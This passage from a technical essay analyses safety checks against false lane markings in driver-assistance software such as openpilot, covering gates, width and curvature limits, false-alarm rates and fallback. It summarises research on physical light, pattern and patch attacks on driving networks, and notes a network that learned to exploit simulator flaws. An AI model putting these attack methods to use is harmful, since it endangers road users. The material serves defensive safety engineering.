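Suppose the road is straight, the lines are correct and the check allows an offset of 0.4 m at 30 m ahead. A path that curves away with a radius of 437 m is 1.03 m off at that distance, so it fails. A path with a radius of 1,400 m is only 0.32 m off and passes. If the same marking bends the path and both lines equally, d(x) stays at zero. Jiao and colleagues' tests showed that the path and the lines can bend together.

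Curvature limits are easy to apply to a path, but road-design rules describe roads, and a path also includes manoeuvres. Suppose the example car changes lanes smoothly, so that after t seconds it has moved sideways by

y(t) = W(t/T − sin(2πt/T)/(2π))

Here W is the lane width and T is the duration of the lane change. The largest sideways acceleration is 2πW/T², and its largest rate of change is 4π²W/T³. For a four-second change across a 3.6 m lane, these are 1.4 m/s² and 2.2 m/s³. The acceleration corresponds to a radius of 546 m, which is above the 437 m minimum. But the rate of change is more than twice the 1 m/s³ of a clothoid with A = R/3, so a check based on that rule would reject the manoeuvre. To pass, the lane change would have to last at least 5.2 s.

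Turns at junctions are also too sharp for the design rules. The 55 m minimum radius at 40 km/h becomes about 14 m at 20 km/h if the side force stays the same, and a right turn into a side street can easily be tighter than that. ISO's looser limits would allow the lane change, but a false path within those limits can take the car to the 0.735 m mark in just under a second.

Jump rejection can't use the path's offset beside the car in version 0.10, because the path starts at the car's current position. That offset is always zero, even if the car is half a metre off centre, so a gate has to compare points farther ahead. When the four-second lane change first appears in the path, the point 30 m ahead moves by 0.40 m, and the example gate of 0.28 m in the section on Kalman tracking would reject it.

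The software could widen the limits when it expects a manoeuvre. *openpilot 0.10.3* describes an input called a "desire", through which OpenPilot's network receives planned turns and lane changes, and a check could use the same input. The checks would then be weaker against false markings during every lane change. Drivers also make reasonable deviations without signalling. The developers list better reactions around parked cars as an improvement in version 0.11, but a check that kept every path within 0.735 m of the lane centre could prevent the car from giving a parked car enough room.

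### Memory without a gate

The driving network in openpilot 0.11 uses ten images from two seconds of driving, during which the example car travels 56 m. Since version 0.9.7, the network has also received its own earlier curvature output, which made steering smoother according to the changelog, NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.7*.

Like a tracker, this memory can reduce the effect of a line that flickers for one frame, because the network also uses the other nine frames. But the driving network has no gain or gate from which an engineer could calculate how far one frame can move the path. The newest frame's influence depends on the content of all ten frames and on millions of learned weights. The network may respond slowly to every marking in a test and still change the path immediately when an unfamiliar marking appears.

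The memory's fixed length also limits how long it can help. Suppose a false marking comes into view 40 m ahead, 1.4 s before the example car reaches it. About 0.6 s after the car arrives, all ten frames contain the marking, so none provides evidence against it. Feeding back the earlier curvature could make the error worse, because once the car begins to follow a false bend, its recent history includes that turn.

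It is possible to write down a bound for a network. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, show for a family of path-planning networks that the planned path can change by at most

A × L × ε

where ε is the largest change to any pixel, L is the sensitivity of the part that reads the image, and A is the amplification in the part that produces the path. However, L is typically very large and tends to grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the bound rules out very little. In practice, they saw paths move by 2 to 5 m when no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range.

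### Attacks on networks that build a road map

Some driving systems use a network to draw a small map of road edges, lane dividers and crossings from several cameras, and then plan a path on it. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* found that these networks tend to draw the two sides of the road as symmetric. The researchers tested two of them on 100 scenes in which one edge turned away while the other stayed fairly straight, as at a fork. Without interference, MapTR drew 31 of these scenes as symmetric and VectorMapNet drew 60.

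The researchers then used a bright light or a printed pattern beside the road to trigger the same mistake. One attack straightened an edge that really turned off, and the other made the edge turn too early. They planned routes on MapTR's maps for 100 such scenes:

| Result | No attack | Light | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner could not reach at least one destination (straightened edge) | 27% | 44% | 44% |
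| Planned path crossed the real road edge (early turn) | 10% | 27% | 21% |

They also recorded images at eight real locations. The network straightened the edge at one location without interference, at all eight with the light and at seven with the pattern. Early turns were harder to cause. The light caused them at three locations and the pattern at two. These tests used one chosen position per location, and the map didn't steer the car, so they don't show what a tracker would have done with a longer sequence. The effect also weakens once the car has passed the light or pattern. In one traffic test, a passing vehicle that hid the turn caused the same error without any attacker.

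A parallelism check would be counterproductive when the network straightens an edge that really turns away at an exit. It would accept the false map, whose edges are parallel, and might reject the correct one. Missing an exit is mostly harmless for a car that only has to stay on the main road. An early turn is more dangerous. The check could detect one if the two edges stopped being parallel, but in at least one case the network drew both edges turning together.

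Low confidence would not reveal the error either. The researchers estimated MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. The uncertainty was 0.178 when the network wrongly drew a symmetric road and 0.464 when it drew an asymmetric one. A defence like that of Jiao and colleagues, which reacts when confidence drops, would therefore tend to accept the wrong map.

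The same interference affected VAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. Its average path error over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 to 3.71 m. Extra training on asymmetric roads reduced MapTR's share of scenes with unreachable destinations by up to 11% and its share with unsafe paths by up to 3%.

### Attacks on planners that choose from a list of paths

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four planners that each start with a fixed list of possible paths, with list sizes ranging from 20 to 16,384. A network scores every path against the camera images, and the car takes the path with the highest score without a further geometric check. Two of the planners also score lane keeping and staying on the road, but the network produces those scores too.

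The researchers digitally pasted patches onto other vehicles in recorded images, knowing the full details of each network. In a test on one recorded drive, no planned path left the road or went the wrong way, with or without the patch. But the patch raised the collision rate for all four planners, and doubled it for DiffusionDrive, from 16.7% to 33.3%. All the percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so the test probably covered only 12 scenes, and the doubling would mean two more collisions.

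A larger test on half of the benchmark's 136 drives is more informative. Each cell shows the rate without the patch, followed by the rate with it.

| Planner | Collision | Off the road | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.30% → 13.56% | 1.86% → 1.17% | 1.96% → 1.15% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.34% → 10.68% | 1.15% → 2.11% | 0.62% → 0.64% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.59% → 9.12% | 0.36% → 1.47% | 0.11% → 0.28% |
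| GTRS-Dense | 0.69% → 2.90% | 1.22% → 1.50% | 0.33% → 0.35% |

The off-road and wrong-way rates here were low but not zero. DiffusionDrive had ten times as many collisions and slightly fewer paths off the road. A car can stay centred in its lane while driving straight into the vehicle ahead, so the width, curvature and jump checks would not flag the error. The patches were not on the road, so there was also no false line to reject. A check would need the distance to the vehicle ahead, preferably from a radar that the patch doesn't affect.

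However, when the researchers slightly changed every pixel of the front camera image, off-road paths rose from 2% to 32% for DiffusionDrive and from 4% to 60% for GTRS-DP. Making these changes requires access to the camera feed. Comparing the planned paths with correct lane lines could have exposed many of the off-road ones. Limits on acceleration alone would have exposed far fewer for DiffusionDrive, since only 3.8% of its paths broke the benchmark's comfort limits.

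Bouzidi and colleagues suggest putting a non-learned geometric filter between the scores and the steering, but they did not test one. They say it would need a "reliable geometric oracle", meaning a trustworthy source for where the road runs. Lane lines from the same camera image may not be reliable enough.

Lane geometry checks also can't detect some of the errors in ordinary accidents. In September 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into OpenPilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The findings are preliminary. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), points out that a device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car.

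### Learned paths or explicit geometry

The main argument for path networks is that roads often have no usable lines, such as at junctions, on ramps and on worn stretches. There, a system that needs two lines has to guess the lane width, continue on its last estimate or stop steering. A path network can use the kerb, the traffic and the shape of the road, much as a driver does. The argument is plausible, and OpenPilot's developers have kept to the approach for four years. Their changelog for version 0.8.15 lists better lane centring and less weaving, but gives no figures comparing old and new versions on roads with missing lines.

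Explicit geometry is easier to test. OpenPilot still has conventional safety checks in the software that connects it to the car. Because these checks compare a value with a threshold, the developers only need to test values near each threshold, and doing so cut their testing time by 31%. They also plant errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them, which now takes 30 seconds.

A driving network has no list of thresholds to check, and it may learn behavior that its developers didn't intend. OpenPilot's developers found that the network learned to exploit flaws in the images from their older, hand-coded simulator. They expect a world model larger than the driving network to prevent this, and they can test whether it does in simulation and on the road. But such tests can only find the largest error among the situations they include, whereas the limits calculated for a gate or a curvature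 check also cover markings that nobody has tested.

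## All the checks together: what passes, false alarms and fallback

A false lane that passes one check may fail another. Four false lanes show how the checks work together for the example car at 100 km/h on a straight road:

- An extra line: a false line runs parallel to the left line and 0.5 m inside it, while the real line stays visible.
- A shared bend: both lines appear to enter a bend of 437 m radius through the shortest clothoid that German rules allow.
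- A replaced line: the camera loses the left line and detects a parallel marking 0.25 m farther out.
- A line in a gap: the road has no markings, as in a junction, and one false line leads away with the same shape as the shared bend.

The table uses the settings from earlier sections, including a remembered width of 3.6 m with a tolerance of 0.3 m, a gate of 0.28 m and a CUSUM threshold of 10. The last two rows give the remaining error in the lane centre.

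| Check | Extra line | Shared bend | Replaced line | Line in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fit (residuals) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Curvature limits | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Width from 2.7 to 4.5 m | Passes at 3.1 m | Passes | Passes at 3.85 m | Cannot run |
| Remembered width | Fails | Passes | Passes | Cannot run |
| Parallelism | Passes | Passes | Passes | Cannot run |
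| Gate | Fails | Passes if the bend appears gradually | Passes | No earlier track |
| CUSUM | No alarm, since the real line still fits | No alarm once the tracker adapts | No alarm; the sum peaks at 6 | No earlier track |
| Error, lines averaged | 0 | 0.735 m after 1.64 s, 2.6 m after 2.5 s | 0.125 m | Does not apply |
| Error, false line alone | 0 | Same as above | 0.25 m | 0.735 m after 1.64 s, 2.6 m after 2.5 s |

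The zero error for the extra line depends on the tracker already following the real line. If the software has just restarted, it may choose the false line, giving an error of 0.25 m with averaging or 0.5 m without. In Sato and colleagues' tests, ordinary painted lines succeeded in misleading the software in 2.5% to 54% of scenarios, which shows that it can follow a false line even when the real one is visible.

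The replaced line passes every check, but it is fairly harmless in a 3.6 m lane. In a 2.7 m lane, the same car has 28.5 cm of clearance on each side, and steering by the false line alone would reduce that to 3.5 cm on one side.

### Which checks cover for each other

The gate and the remembered width each catch errors that the other misses. If one line drifts outward at 1 m/s, every frame passes the gate, but the lane becomes 0.3 m too wide after about 0.3 s. If both lines jump 0.5 m to the left, the width stays the same, but the gate rejects the jump.

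The curvature limits and the parallelism check also each catch errors that the other misses. If only one line follows a bend of 437 m radius, it passes the curvature limits but fails the parallelism check, because the lane becomes far too wide ahead. If both lines follow a bend of 200 m radius, they stay parallel but exceed the curvature limit.

An error can pass all of these checks if it affects both lines, grows gradually and has a shape that road designers allow. The shared bend meets all three conditions. The checks compare each line with the other line, with its own past and with roads in general, but none of them uses information about where this particular road goes. Comparing the lines with the car's own motion may reveal a false bend that moves with the camera, but only until the car starts to follow it. Xu and colleagues' check of the pixels along each line could help if the false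 bend runs over bare asphalt.

The gate, the CUSUM test and the remembered width all lose their history when the software restarts its tracks, so a designer can't count them as three independent safeguards.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a similar limitation in monitors that check for other vehicles. A monitor simpler than the system it checks can detect only some of that system's errors. The paper therefore focuses on errors large enough to be dangerous, and uses about 1 m, roughly half a lane width, as its benchmark for position. That benchmark is sensible for choosing which vehicle to follow, but a lane-keeping car can leave its lane with a smaller error.

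### The cost of a tighter gate

Tightening the gate would catch the replaced line only at first. In the example filter, raising the share of correct measurements rejected from 1% to 5% narrows the gate from 0.28 to 0.22 m, so it rejects a 0.25 m jump. But the gate widens while the filter coasts, and it accepts the false line on the 12th frame, after about 0.55 s. The tighter gate also rejects about 3,600 correct measurements an hour instead of 720.

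Even at 720 an hour, a single rejection can't trigger an alarm. The software could wait for several in a row. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms per hour from k consecutive rejections is

72,000 × 0.99 × 0.01ᵏ

An hour has 72,000 frames, and the factor 0.99 ensures that each run of rejections is counted only once. Three rejections in a row would happen about once in 14 hours, and the third would come only a tenth of a second after the first.

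Real errors are rarely independent. Worn paint, glare or a wet patch can affect the camera for many frames, and a filter that has drifted may reject one correct measurement after another. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates correlated missed detections of other vehicles by switching between detecting and missing a vehicle, with average durations of up to 10 s for each state.

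In the same model, suppose the gate still rejects 1% of correct measurements overall, but after each rejection there is an 80% chance that it also rejects the next one. A run of rejections then lasts five frames on average, or a quarter of a second.

| Consecutive rejections needed | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, runs averaging 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | 144 |
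| 2 | 7 | 115 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 92 |
| 5 | 0.000007 | 59 |
| 10 | practically none | 19 |
| 20 | practically none | 2 |

With these longer runs, the software must wait for 24 consecutive rejections, or 1.2 s, to keep false alarms below one an hour. A car following the shared bend reaches the 0.735 m mark in 1.64 s, so the wait would take up most of that time even if the gate rejected the bend.

Even one false alarm an hour may be too many. If a driver meets one dangerous false marking in 1,000 hours (an illustrative figure), a rule that needs 20 rejections would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each useful alarm. The rarer such markings are, the worse this ratio gets.

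### Real roads that fail the width checks

Some real lanes fail the width checks because road authorities built or marked them wider or narrower than the checks allow. FHWA's *Lane Width* gives standard US widths of 3.6 m on freeways, 2.7 to 3.6 m on local roads and 3.6 to 9.2 m on one-lane ramps. In Texas, TxDOT's *Lane and Shoulder Widths* sets a width of 14 ft for ramps without kerbs and 22 ft for ramps with them.

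Authorities also narrow existing lanes. FHWA's *Use of Narrow Lanes and Narrow Shoulders on Freeways* describes reducing 12 ft lanes to 11 or 10.5 ft to add a lane. For work zones, *Shoulder Work with Minor Encroachment* (2009), a page from the US manual on signs and markings, recommends lanes at least 10 ft wide. It allows 9 ft for short-term work on quiet, slow roads without large trucks.

The next table shows how these lanes fare in the two width checks when the example car arrives from a 3.6 m lane.

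| Lane | Width | Limits of 2.7 and 4.5 m | Remembered width, ±0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane narrowed to 11 ft | 3.35 m | Passes | Passes |
| Freeway lane narrowed to 10.5 ft | 3.20 m | Passes | Fails |
| Work zone, usual minimum | 3.05 m | Passes | Fails |
| Work zone, short-term minimum | 2.74 m | Passes by 4 cm | Fails |
| Texas ramp without kerbs | 4.27 m | Passes | Fails |
| Texas ramp with kerbs | 6.71 m | Fails | Fails |

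Every failure in this table would be a false alarm.

Some manufacturers accept this drawback. In *Safety Impact Evaluation of a Narrow Automated Vehicle-Exclusive Reversible Lane*, Ghanipoor Machiani, Jahangiri and colleagues (2021) reviewed products on sale in 2019 and found a Hyundai system whose lane sensing worked only in lanes 10 to 15 ft (3.0 to 4.6 m) wide. That range excludes the narrowest lanes on local roads and in work zones, and the widest ramps.

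Narrow lanes also make small errors more dangerous. According to FHWA's guide to narrow lanes, a truck of the maximum legal width has 21 inches (53 cm) on each side in a 12 ft lane and 15 inches (38 cm) in an 11 ft lane, not counting mirrors. An error that is safe for the example car could put this truck into the next lane.

In work zones, the painted lines may be wrong. The lane width recommended in the manual is measured to the near face of the cones or barriers, which may stand inside the old painted lane. The painted lines can therefore be the right distance apart while part of the lane between them is closed.

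The current manual, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), calls for removing conflicting markings in long-term work. Crews on shorter projects may leave them where removal is impracticable and guide drivers with closely spaced cones or similar devices. For one common layout, the maximum spacing in feet is half the speed in mph, or 30 ft (9 m) at 60 mph. Drivers can understand this arrangement, but a gate may favour the old paint because that paint continues the existing track.

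### Merges and exits

Where two lanes merge, the outer lines converge, so the parallelism check fails even when the lines are detected correctly. At an exit, the lines diverge. The gore, a paved triangle between the ramp and the main road, has a painted line on each side but is not a lane.

A Tesla Model X drove into such a gore in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver, probably distracted by a phone game and relying too much on the system, did not respond.

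Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reports the sequence from the car's data:

1. About 5.9 s before impact, the system began steering left.
2. About 5 s before impact, it lost the lane lines and began following lines to the left, towards the gore.
3. About 3.5 s before impact, it detected a right-hand line with high confidence. The car was then nearly centred in the gore, and the system was tracking the lines on both sides.

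Both lines were official road markings, so a test for genuine paint would have passed them. Confidence was also high at that stage, so it gave no warning. The two lines of a gore spread apart, so a parallelism check might have detected the problem, but the published accounts don't give the widths the software measured. Investigators couldn't say exactly why the car steered left, but they suspected a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead.

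Better markings can reduce such cases. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), recommends dotted extensions of the edge line along ramps and wherever an extra lane begins. Its earlier *California MUTCD 2026 Edition (DRAFT)* (2024) also lists chevrons inside exit gores to distinguish the gores from lanes. With markings like these, a designer could set tighter limits without causing as many false alarms.

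### What the car does after a rejection

After a check rejects the lane, the software still has to steer the car or return control to the driver, and either option can fail.

**Coasting** works for a brief gap on a straight road, but if the check has wrongly rejected a real bend, it can be as dangerous as following a false one. If a real road bends like the shared bend and the car carries straight on, it reaches the 0.735 m mark after 1.64 s, the same time as when it follows the false bend on a straight road.

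The prediction also becomes outdated if rejections continue. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in a drone and ground robot system. When confidence was low much of the time, the fallback left the robot with outdated steering commands. The paper studies a compromise in which new predictions can still change the command, but only by a limited amount.

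When the software estimates the lane centre from only one line, the centre error doubles if it keeps the false line and drops the real one, as with the patent for detecting lane splits.

**Reduced steering authority.** The software can follow the estimated lane boundary less closely when its confidence in that boundary is lower, as the patent *Modifying vehicle behavior based on confidence in lane estimation* describes. This gives the driver more time to respond to a false bend, but it also limits the system's steering on real bends. If the system followed only bends gentle enough to keep the example car inside the mark for 2.5 s (a radius of at least 3,280 m), the driver would have to do the rest of the steering on most real bends at this speed.

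**Handing over to the driver.** Under UN Regulation No 171, a system that detects it has exceeded its limits must switch to stand-by, notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. Manufacturers must also take steps against rapid switching between active and stand-by modes, which could otherwise happen when a lane estimate is close to a threshold.

A handover needs time and an attentive driver. If the software waits 1.2 s to confirm a problem and the driver takes another 2.5 s to respond, the example car travels about 103 m. The driver in Mountain View did not steer or brake in the last 5.9 s before the crash. Wagman reports that Tesla later changed its software to give earlier alerts when the car detected no hands on the wheel and either had no valid lane line and no vehicle ahead, or had an unusual lane line. Such an alert depends on the software detecting a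 problem, so the shared bend might not trigger it.

### A marking that switches the system off

If the system switches off steering assistance when it detects an implausible lane, a false marking that fails the checks can still cause harm. Old paint left after roadworks could do this by accident. An attacker would also find this easier than passing the checks, because the marking would not need to imitate a real lane.

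On a straight road, the driver may have several seconds to take over. On a bend with a 437 m radius at 100 km/h, a car that suddenly stopped turning would be 0.735 m off centre after 0.91 s. The wheels take a moment to straighten, which allows slightly more time, but most drivers would still need longer than that to react.

The UN regulation partly addresses this problem. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and continue to help as far as possible. It must also give a visual warning and either a sound or a vibration. But to keep steering, the system needs a lane estimate, and it may have just rejected the only one it had. The regulation leaves the details to the manufacturer's safety concept.

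These rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026, since superseded, to amend the requirements for stand-by mode and continued steering support.

### Lowering the weight of uncertain lines

Jiao and colleagues' software, described in the section on lane width, reduces the weight of an uncertain lane estimate instead of rejecting it outright. It calculates the uncertainty of every point on a line from two sources:

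- The network outputs an expected spread for each point, which reflects noise in the image.
- The software runs the network 20 times with a random 20% of its units switched off. If the results differ widely, the image is probably unlike those in the training data.

Adding the two variances gives the total uncertainty, which the software uses to move each line inward and plan a cautious path. If overall confidence is below a threshold, the final path is

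(1 − p) × cautious path + p × original path

Here p is the combined confidence in the two lines, calculated with the same formula as OpenPilot's total weight. If each line has a confidence of 0.2, p is 0.36. With that value, an original path 1 m off centre and a cautious path 0.1 m off give a final path 0.42 m off. The false estimate still affects the steering, but much less than before.

Jiao and colleagues report that their method reduced the car's largest sideways deviation by 55% to 90% compared with the original OpenPilot, with a median reduction of 67%. These results come from the simulations described earlier, which covered 12 combinations of patch settings. They don't measure how often the method would prevent a crash on a real road.

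The weighting formula probably explains only part of the improvement. If both lines are equally uncertain, moving each inward by the same amount leaves the midpoint unchanged, so the cautious path would have nearly the same error as the original lines when both bend together. Braking, the reuse of earlier estimates, the extra weight on nearby points and changes to the steering controller could all have contributed. Tests on recorded images showed that reusing earlier estimates helped, but the paper gives no separate figures for the other changes.

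The formula printed in the paper also misplaces the path when the two lines have unequal uncertainty, because it averages the lines' positions. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, would put the path 0.36 m from the centre of a correctly detected 3.6 m lane. The software could avoid this by first moving each line half a lane width towards the centre, as OpenPilot did.

False alarms are still a problem with this method, because low confidence also triggers emergency braking. The modified car stayed centred in normal driving on the recorded highway, but that road was straight, and the paper gives no count of unnecessary braking over longer drives. Braking hard because of worn lane markings could cause a rear-end collision, even if the steering remained correct.

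Trisovic and colleagues (2025) account for uncertainty in the steering controller itself, which considers several possible road shapes at once and chooses a path that keeps a safety margin across them. With ten shapes, the controller steered more cautiously than with a single estimated centre line and stayed farther from places where a perception error could take the car off the track. This protects against ordinary uncertainty about the road, but if the camera reports a false bend with high confidence, the possible road shapes are likely to bend the same way.
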